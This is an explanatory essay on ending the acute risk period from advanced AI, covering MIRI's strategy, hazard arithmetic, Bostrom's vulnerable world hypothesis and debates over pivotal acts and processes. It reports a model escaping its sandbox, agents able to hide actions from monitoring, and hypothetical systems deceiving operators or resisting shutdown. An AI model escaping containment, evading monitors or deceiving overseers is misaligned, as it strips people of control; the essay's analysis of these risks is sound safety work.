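# Ending the acute risk period from advanced AI, with and without superhuman systems

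## What the acute risk period is and what would end it

The acute risk period is the time during which AI has a substantial chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, because someone could build a dangerous system and nothing reliably prevents it. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, most clearly through extinction but also through an irreversible collapse or dystopia. Nobody knows how large the yearly chance is, and some researchers doubt that AI poses such a danger at all. The debate about ending the period is therefore about what would remove the danger if it is real.

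Writers have proposed several ways to end the acute risk period. Governments could enforce a worldwide stop to the development of more capable general AI. People with enhanced intelligence could solve the technical problems that make advanced AI dangerous. AI about as good as human experts could build defences and do safety research. Or a single AI system far beyond human ability could intervene decisively, for instance by preventing all other projects from building a catastrophic system. The literature calls this kind of intervention a pivotal act, and some writers hold that only a pivotal act would work.

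### The AI systems in question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Expert-level and superhuman AI are defined by their abilities rather than their effects. Expert-level AI is about as good as leading human professionals at most intellectual work, including AI research, but not far beyond them. A superhuman system is far better than the best humans at the tasks that matter for this subject, such as strategy, persuasion and inventing technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses a slightly stricter definition. Its briefing on extinction risk defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can "substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones (MIRI, 2024).

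The prospects of any plan that relies on expert-level AI depend partly on how long the world has such AI before it has superhuman AI. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, holds that systems with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. If so, such a plan would have little time to work. It would look much better if the step took many years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a problem because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They run a training process that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but a system that scores well in training can still act on some other goal afterwards. This is a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in a superhuman one, even if its developers meant no harm.

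Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. It limits who can build which systems, but that limit changes over time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its language model of March 2023, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The newer model took little more than a quarter of the training compute, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what language models can do, against 126 for GPT-4. Both compute figures are estimates and exclude the compute used to run the models, but it is clear enough that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, has been improving. As it improves, more actors can build a given system, even without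 more chips.

### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

The usual account of the acute risk period comes from a fundraising post by MIRI (2017). Under the heading "Strategic background", MIRI described reasoning backward from a desired outcome. It asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, then repeated the question for each answer until it reached something people can do today. The post refers to "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

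The chain starts with good long-run outcomes for all sentient beings. MIRI thought people could say very little with confidence about what such outcomes look like. Someone who rushed to lock in one conception of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes in picturing the goal and in trying to reach it.

So step two is a stable period in which humanity can put off decisions about the long-run future until people are fit to make them. During this period, MIRI suggests, humanity might for example gain decision-makers with better judgment and reasoning skills, and fully solve alignment for autonomous AI systems.

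Step three is ending the acute risk period. If AI may well cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, everyone has to act under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that pressure to have catastrophic results. It therefore wanted to remove the urgent danger first and think about the future afterward.

Step four is a technology that removes the danger. MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this but named none. In a comment on a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a reader asked which technologies MIRI had in mind and guessed whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and intelligence enhancement. The next four steps in the chain lead from this technology to a limited AI system that would develop it, and to the research such a system would require.

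The same follow-up post corrected the common misreading that the list was MIRI's plan. The list was a forecast of the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things went well. Such a forecast does not prove that each step is necessary, and MIRI added that other, less likely paths to a good outcome also deserved some of the world's resources.

Some of the steps are also stronger than others. The move from a stable period to an end of the acute risk needs little more than the premise that people make irreversible decisions badly when rushed. The danger of locking in a mistake, which MIRI gives as the reason for step two, is about as strong an objection as there could be to skipping the stable period and leaving the whole question of the future to the first powerful system. The reader who asked about technologies pointed out that MIRI had once favoured something like this and had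 never explained why it changed its mind.

Step four, that the period must be ended by a technology, is weaker. An agreement between governments might also end the period, or at least suspend it, and MIRI has since begun to campaign for one. The remaining steps tie the technology to AI, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Delaying, lowering and ending the danger

People speak of "reducing AI risk" when they mean quite different things, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let *h* be the hazard: the chance per year of an existential catastrophe from AI, given that none has happened so far. Add up the hazard over a stretch of *T* years, and the chance of surviving that stretch is

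S(T) = exp( −∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt ).

With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the total hazard over 50 years is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the chance of survival is e⁻¹, or about 37%. (Compounding once a year instead of continuously gives 36%.) The table compares this case with three others.

| Hazard | Survival after 50 years | After 100 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 37% | 14% | 0% |
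| None for ten years, then 2% a year | 45% | 17% | 0% |
| 1% a year throughout | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 2% at first, halving every five years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A ten-year delay moves the whole survival curve ten years to the right without changing its shape. Halving the hazard helps more, but it only doubles the time the world has, so the chance of survival falls to 37% after 100 years instead of 50. In the last row, the hazard halves every five years, so the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.02 × 5 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The chance of survival therefore never falls below e^(−0.144), or about 87%. Most of the risk still comes early, with half of the total falling in the first five years and three quarters in the first ten.

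These hazards are illustrative, and the 2% is not based on any measurement. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who called a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a year, which would leave a 77% chance of surviving 50 years. But in April 2024 Hinton also said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, so even his own figures do not imply a single hazard.

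Two halts of equal length can differ greatly in value, almost entirely because of what happens after them. Suppose safety research halves the hazard every five years during a ten-year halt, so that development resumes at a hazard of 0.5% a year. If the halving then continues, the chance of surviving for all time rises to about 96%. If the research ends with the halt and the hazard stays at 0.5%, the chance of surviving the first 50 years, counting the halt, is about 82%, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

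The acute risk period could end without the hazard falling forever. That very demanding standard belongs to a related idea, existential security, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's goal in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines it as a state in which existential risk from every source is low and stays low. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, since better institutions and a better understanding of the risks keep reducing risk in later centuries, and since the stock of new dangerous technologies may run out. The forum post *What is existential security*, which collects the relevant passages from Ord, rightly adds that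 a steady hazard would also do if it were low enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it, which means establishing lasting safeguards. Ending the acute risk period belongs mostly to preserving. Ord wants existential security to be followed by a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future, which is close to MIRI's stable period, but his entry condition is stricter. If the hazard from AI dropped from 2% a year to 0.01% a year, the acute risk period would be over by any sensible reading, because a century of unhurried thought would carry a risk of about 1%. But Ord calls 1% a century only an excellent start, and the world would still face engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

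### Why the danger does not pass by itself

Advanced AI may not become safer as people get used to it, as new technologies often do, because of how the world is organised. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest account of this concern. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He counts as devastation events short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

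The semi-anarchic default condition has three components:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do what nearly everyone condemns.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
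- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom lists AI among the fields from which a black ball might come. It fits his scheme in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first applies while a dangerous system takes enormous amounts of compute. Only some companies and states can then build one, but they have reasons to go ahead. Bostrom gives a parallel from 1942, when the Manhattan Project's scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not. If they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, the project's leaders would have wished for the ten years. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait, even though nobody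 wanted the catastrophe.

Later, as algorithmic efficiency improves, the same system may come within reach of thousands of groups. Motives then matter in another way, because one reckless or murderous group may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Reducing the number of such groups helps less than one would expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from an easily used black ball by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether causing the devastation would take one such person or thousands.

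Bostrom distinguishes two ways out of a vulnerability. It closes when protective technology makes it affordable to stop the damage, or when the dangerous capability is lost. Failing that, the world can stabilise the vulnerability by changing the default condition. Of four possibilities, he sees limited promise in restricting technology and in changing people's motives, and puts more weight on global governance and on preventive policing, which he takes to mean pervasive surveillance. He thinks stopping all invention would be hopeless and ruinous, but that giving up particular dangerous lines of work can make sense. A halt to more capable AI would be a restriction of that narrower kind. Bostrom also counts institutional designs as technology, and in that broad sense a treaty could fill the fourth place in MIRI's chain.

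### Three tests for any proposal

If several actors can each build the dangerous system, the total hazard is roughly the sum of their separate hazards over time. This gives three tests for a proposal: whether it covers all of those actors, whether it covers enough years, and what happens to the hazard afterward.

To pass the *coverage* test, a proposal must reach every actor able to build the dangerous system. If five developers each contribute 0.4 percentage points of the 2% annual risk and four of them stop for good, the chance of surviving 50 years rises from 37% to 82%. But the fifth still adds 0.4% a year, so the chance of survival falls to 50% after about 170 years. This calculation also assumes that the fifth developer carries on as before, when it might slow down once its rivals are gone, or see an opportunity and speed up. As compute requirements fall, more actors become able to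 build the system, so a proposal that passes this test today can fail it in ten years.

How long a measure must last depends on the proposal. A halt must last until the research needed to make development safe is finished, while a defence must keep working as attackers improve.

The exit test is whether something follows that makes continued emergency effort unnecessary. Nuclear weapons show why it is needed as a separate test. As Bostrom notes, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have them. That is a respectable record on coverage and duration, but the threat of nuclear annihilation remains. Each generation has to maintain deterrence and inspections, and still depends on luck. If the effort slackens, the danger can rise again. MIRI's stable period requires more than this, because people who must work every year to avert disaster are still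 making decisions under pressure.

A proposal can be worth carrying out even if it would not end the acute risk period. For example, Bostrom argues that slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones can be useful for gaining a little time, but does not by itself solve a problem that persists.

### A six-month pause by one company

Suppose the leading AI company stops training more capable models for six months while everyone else carries on. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in August 2026, when OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Training of the most capable models resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier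 AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The six-month pause immediately fails on coverage. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the frontier would move about 7 points during the pause, a little less than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The leader is not that far ahead. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, but by Epoch AI's count the longest lead of any other model was little more than three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures count models, not companies, so some of the changes may be companies overtaking their own models.

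Others would catch up later. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers for anyone to run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a home computer's graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less. These lags might grow a little during a pause, since followers learn from the leader, and a general capability score is only a rough guide to danger. But unless the paused company was the only one close to building a dangerous system, someone else would probably build one during the pause or soon after it.

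The length of a pause is no better a guide to how much risk it removes. If the risk is 2% a year, the risk over six months is about 1%. A six-month pause by one company would remove all of that only if the company were the source of all the risk. If it contributes a fifth, the pause produces a one-time reduction of 0.2 percentage points.

What happens after the pause depends on how the company uses it. OpenAI used its September pause to block its models' internet access and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. That is a real gain that outlasts the pause, though perhaps not by as much as one would like. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several further weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to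 keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Such repairs make one company's systems safer, but not its competitors'. Bostrom argued more generally that caution by the first actor to reach a hidden danger helps only if incautious actors don't rush in behind it, or if something else stabilises the world in the meantime. A six-month pause could contribute to that if it produced a safety method that every developer then adopted, or if it persuaded the other developers to stop as well.

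## Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a reference website. Many of his critics agree that the acute risk period has to end, but they object to one group ending it with one action. Some propose a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions together bring about the same result.

### The Arbital definition

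In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their counterparts, existential catastrophes, make a large negative difference on the same timescale. According to the same page, by late 2021 researchers used the term for good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability. Giving alignment researchers decades of unhurried time would therefore count as a pivotal act, even though they might still fail.

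Yudkowsky calls "pivotal" a "guarded" term because he expected people to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather study how robotic cars put lorry drivers out of work, because they know they can finish that paper. They can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but each is only one influence among many. If each of the three links passes on a twentieth of the effect, only 1/8,000 of it remains.

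Yudkowsky's other example is an AI system so tightly confined that it can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. It might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research, but the world would be in as much danger as before. He adds that MIRI would change its view if someone found a sufficiently clever use for such a system.

People have stretched the term anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI systems that only make predictions, equates a pivotal act with anything that substantially reduces existential risk from AI. Its first candidate is producing safety research, but "advancing" the field without solving alignment is the kind of contribution Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. Another is earning money from technological forecasts and spending it on safety, but Yudkowsky expressly lists making a billion dollars on the stock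 market as not pivotal.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they are catastrophic, and the other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs. The dealing continues until an ace or some other card stops it. If each draw has a chance *r* of being a red ace and *b* of being a black one, and these chances stay constant, then the chance that the first ace is red is

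P(red first) = r / (r + b).

The speed of dealing does not appear in the formula. Adding ordinary cards makes both kinds of ace rarer in the same proportion, so it makes no difference either. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A joker that permanently stops aces from appearing also transforms the game, but Yudkowsky does not say this is necessarily good, presumably because it rules out the red aces too.

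A card that raises the share from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Even if only the eight billion people now alive count, one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, so "pivotal" is not a measure of what is worth doing. Forty such cards would take the share from 50% to 90%, and Yudkowsky would call a single card that did this pivotal.

The comparison leaves out that a red ace ends the game only if someone uses the good superintelligence to prevent bad ones. Otherwise, the dealing continues and a black ace could still come up.

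Several of Yudkowsky's examples of potential pivotal acts rely on a limited AI system, which does a particular task and is safer to build because it does not do everything else.

| Potential pivotal acts | Borderline | Not pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone else | A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies | Curing cancer |
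| Using limited AI to upload people and run them at speeds closer to an AI's | A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics |
| Using limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences, if possible only temporarily and with acceptable damage | | A very expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points and is unreliable in people who are already very smart |
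| Using limited AI to develop nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the above | | Making a billion dollars on the stock market |
| | | Robotic cars putting drivers out of work |

Yudkowsky does not explain why the world government is only borderline, but the tests of coverage, duration and exit suggest a reason. A world government would have no rival states. It would still have to find small groups within its territory, which becomes harder as algorithmic efficiency improves. It would also have to keep watching until alignment was solved, without collapsing, splitting or losing interest. Monitoring does not itself make advanced AI safe, but the government could end the acute risk period if it used the time to solve alignment. If it only monitored, it would have stabilised the vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms, without closing it, and everyone's safety would depend on the monitoring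 never failing.

### When a delay counts

In the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complained that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Such a delay postpones the risk without ending it. But Yudkowsky's own list of pivotal acts includes preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", so he cannot have meant to exclude every delay.

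A commenter replying to Raemon resolved the difficulty by explaining that a delay can be pivotal if a second step turns the years gained into a lasting solution. Six years are enough, for example, if some other plan is certain to succeed provided humanity survives that long after the first AGI. Another commenter wanted to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in the meantime, expecting the problem to be much easier once researchers knew what AGI looked like. Without such a second step, a delay is worth only the extra years. According to another comment, some of the people who had been calling delays pivotal had not realized this.

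The delay must be long enough for the second step, and nobody knows how long that research will take. Suppose it has the same chance of succeeding every year and takes ten years on average. A ten-year delay would then be long enough with probability 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, and a 20-year delay with probability of about 86%. The commenter who proposed the two-step reading preferred acts that let humanity delay for as long as necessary, since plans to do something very new by a fixed date often fail. An open-ended delay has no such deadline, but someone has to keep it in force.

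### A laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals

The most contentious proposal is that the first company to build an aligned AGI should use it to disable every other AGI project. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for this, at least a dozen of them seriously. By his account, they argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with extreme care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, for instance with drones carrying tiny charges that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

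Critch accepts both premises, except that he would speak of what the *world* lets other projects do. He rejects the conclusion because a company that has AGI need not shut down the others by itself. It would probably develop other startling capabilities on the way to AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

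He also thinks the intention alone does harm, years before anyone can act on it. Rival companies would race harder, because whoever came second would lose all say over the future and the chance to try its own approach to safety. Departing employees would spread word of the plan, and rivals would fear for their physical safety, since a raid on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. The company would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as it grew, they would begin to suspect one another of defecting. In a later post, Critch adds that an employee who would violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might do the same to the employer, and leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive. If the company got its powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down.

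These are predictions, and Critch cites no cases to support them. They are plausible enough, though one commenter thought companies already had so many reasons to race that this one would hardly matter.

A more concrete problem is how states would respond. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the company should do after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories and resume AI development in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the company would need an AI able to defeat every military, and would probably have to govern afterwards. Building an AI that could do all this safely might not be much easier than solving alignment in full. Another commenter conceded that destroying the chips would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones, and suggested AI-written propaganda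 or long-lived nanomachines as examples that weren't meant to be realistic.

Critch wants humanity to have some kind of off switch. He supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country develops one unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build and use these weapons. If an AGI designs or directs the attack, another danger is that it may be deceiving its operators.

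He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to be planning any such act. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues, however, that if the first company to align a powerful AI does nothing to stop the others, its success does not reduce existential risk, so global regulation of hardware and data must reduce it instead.

### Dividing the work among many institutions

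In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months after his first post, Critch distinguished the result from the way of reaching it. A pivotal outcome is a change that moves humanity onto a safe path. It can come about through a pivotal act, in which a single institution imposes it, or a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each bring about part of it.

Critch's example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while different governments install them in their own territories. Critch thinks this would be safer than a single act because it does not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because it would not keep alarming others with the prospect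 of one group drastically changing the world alone, and because no laboratory would have to recruit developers who think like "villains". He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no AI system weak enough to be passively safe could carry out a pivotal act, and takes it as a reason not to entrust the whole task to one actor. But he does not predict that a distributed process will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had spoken of burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI, to be frank about how frightening such measures are, since a vaguer proposal would only sound gentler. This is a good objection to the immune system, which is coercive no matter how many institutions share the work. It is a weaker objection to the general distinction between acts and processes,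 because Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the outcome would be good enough. A process can also leave power more evenly spread if no single state controls every part.

The example also has a technical weakness. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, argued in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that engineers could make the monitoring computers very hard to hack, for example by restricting what messages they accept and having people review each alarm. The weak point would be the method for recognising a rogue AI, which could fail without any hacking. If the network watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would raise 1,000 false alarms, each of which might lead to an attack on harmless equipment. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false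 alarms but miss more real dangers.

Later work puts governments in charge from the start. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a global halt and an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to impose one. This plan is a pivotal process in Critch's sense. Like Critch, the paper leaves open how one country's AI project could convince those of other countries to stop as well, and it lists this among its research questions.

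### Whether coordination is the harder route

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations of dangerous AI would lead governments to act. He compared AI to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned that research, despite many ideas for regulating it and many frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be harder because its dangers are less familiar than a plague and because, unlike gain-of-function research, it has a giant economic incentive behind it. A year later he partly retracted this, saying that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI development, so he owed Critch some credit, though perhaps not much.

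Wentworth's main complaint was that Critch had listed the problems of a unilateral act without comparing them with the problems of a joint one. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. An increase of at least two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, implies that the joint route has at most a 1% chance of success. Wentworth gave no calculation to support his estimate, and anyone who thinks governments have even a 5% chance would have to reject it.

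Yudkowsky was equally pessimistic. He said it was "obviously impossible in real life" for humanity to develop Critch's emergency devices, and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch answered that he might even take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive. Critch thinks people should work on cooperation even if it will probably fail, partly because working on the alternative makes cooperation harder.

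One commenter proposed that a company build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to impose a shutdown, and act alone only if they refuse and other projects continue. Another commenter pointed out that the company would have to decide when to stop waiting, and that it might decide to act very early based on a cost-benefit calculation. Rivals who learned of the fallback would also have most of the same reasons to be afraid.

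### Whether a dangerous act can still be necessary

A reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A course of action can be less likely to *cause* a disaster, or less likely to be *followed* by one. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a company that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself without reducing the danger from everyone else.

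This is correct if all other routes lead to extinction, because the dangers that Critch describes would then be reasons to carry out the act carefully, not to abandon it. The commenter compared a pivotal act to a specific key that fits a specific lock, and did not want people to stigmatise discussion of it before they knew whether they needed the key. But the argument does not show that the act is necessary. For that, one also has to show that governments will not act in time and that no combination of smaller measures is enough.

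*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, collects the personal views of eight members of the team. The necessity of a pivotal act was one of the claims they disagreed with most. They agreed that the acute risk period must end, but not that a few actors must end it with a discrete, unilateral action. One of them thought that cooperation between Western AI companies might be enough to end the period, or at least to buy time. Buying time now looks more realistic than ending the period this way, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months.

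### Many layers or one decisive act

Some critics reject the search for decisive acts altogether. One of them, replying to Raemon, compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by changing a large part of the system and adding layers of defence that keep failures from spreading, rather than by making one strong intervention. Heroism can help in an emergency, and the critic granted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But most safety comes from other sources. In AI, some of it might come from ordinary incentives, if aligned systems perform better and developers therefore want them, though the critic did not claim that this would be enough.

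The opposing commenter answered that AGI is new and need not behave like power plants or any other past case. The rule that complex systems rarely change through single decisive events can't be used to predict the exceptions. This is a fair reply, but it isn't evidence that AI is an exception. A defender of the term made the more practical point that many plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

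Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about such contributions. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "backdrop capacity" for a civilisation's general wealth, wisdom, quality of institutions and so on, which is almost exactly the common pool that Yudkowsky's definition excludes. Carlsmith thinks AI labour could improve backdrop capacity in a huge number of ways, at least if AI has time to affect the economy significantly before superintelligence arrives, and that this could make an important difference.

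The combined reliability of many small measures depends on whether any one of them is enough or all of them must succeed. If ten safeguards each independently stop half of the failures that reach them, only about 0.1% of failures get past all ten. But if a plan needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. An agreement that every capable state must join is more like the second case, because a single state that stays out can build the dangerous system. This supports a concern raised against Critch, that plans with many actors accumulate points of failure.

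Layered safeguards have a different weakness, which is that ten of them protect little better than one if a single superhuman system can defeat them all in the same way. Yudkowsky expects something like this, because he thinks a rapid gain in capability could break many safety measures at once. Some of the DeepMind researchers agreed, while one doubted that rapid gains were likely but accepted that they would have this effect if they happened.

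## The argument that weak AI systems cannot end the period

A system is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm even with the wrong goals, and a weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that people carry out with such a system. If one existed, ending the acute risk period with AI would be far less frightening, because humanity could end the period first and solve alignment afterwards. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists.

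### The premises

The argument is spread over several points of the list. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms.
2. A safe, weak system does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one.
3. Stopping every developer takes great power, because some of them will resist.
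4. A system with that much power is not passively safe.
5. Developers cannot teach a system the necessary skills through cheap and harmless trial and error.

If all five are true, anyone who ends the period with AI must use a system that could kill everyone, and must align it first. Yudkowsky thinks people could align such a system with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expects them to have little time and a single attempt.

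He guessed that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. If the powerful actors all hold back, weaker ones will gain that ability later. He said restraint would remove the deadline only if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

People often ask why developers don't use AI for some task that seems safe. Yudkowsky usually answers that the task won't prevent Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. A sponge is passively safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone. For other tasks, he answers that the task takes more powerful thinking than it seems to, so the system that does it is not safe.

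Other researchers dispute much of this. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* counts several of these claims among the most controversial in the list, including that actors cannot cooperate to avoid AGI, that narrow AI is insufficient and that there are no weak pivotal acts.

### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs. He described a fuller version in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An AI system would build nanosystems, molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, and use them only to melt every GPU in the world.

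Yudkowsky uses the example to indicate a level of power, which he calls a mild overestimate of what it would take to stop everyone else from destroying the world in the next six months to three years. He also tests alignment proposals by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because they only work for systems too weak to do it or because a system that could do it would not be easy to align.

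Yudkowsky does not plan to use nanosystems to destroy the world's GPUs, because they would have to find the chips in a complicated open world, which would take far more alignment work than necessary. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align but was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies considered respectable in public debate. The GPU example lets him discuss the necessary power and still tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't intend to do it.

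Because the act is unnamed, nobody can check how much power it needs or whether a safer system could carry it out. Readers have to judge the claim by an example that its author considers excessive.

### Why power would bring danger

Ngo mainly doubted that powerful AI must be dangerous. He thought AI might become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals. For example, a system trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days might never develop a long-term memory, and might lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month. Such systems could help solve the alignment problem before anyone built one that tried to take over.

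Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones at all, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thinks the skills needed for hard science similarly overlap with those needed to outwit people. His main evidence is that natural selection favored humans who were good at chipping handaxes and scheming against rivals, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants, though humans were never selected for that.

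Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about using AI for alignment research, which was Ngo's preferred pivotal act. Designing nanosystems is already dangerous, and a system that solves alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought it would be more sensible to perform some other pivotal act first.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also considered a system that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help a little, but that most of the danger lies in the search for a plan that works. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and changes direction when it meets a mirror. In this analogy, people who try to shut the system down or change its goal are like more fog and mirrors. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the developers themselves,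 and ordinary training gives them no obvious way to get one. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* similarly argues that there is no obvious way to keep a system this capable from adopting dangerous strategies if it doesn't value human survival for its own sake.

Ngo accepted that aligning arbitrarily capable systems looked very difficult, but he was asking about the first systems above human level. He suggested that training might produce one that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

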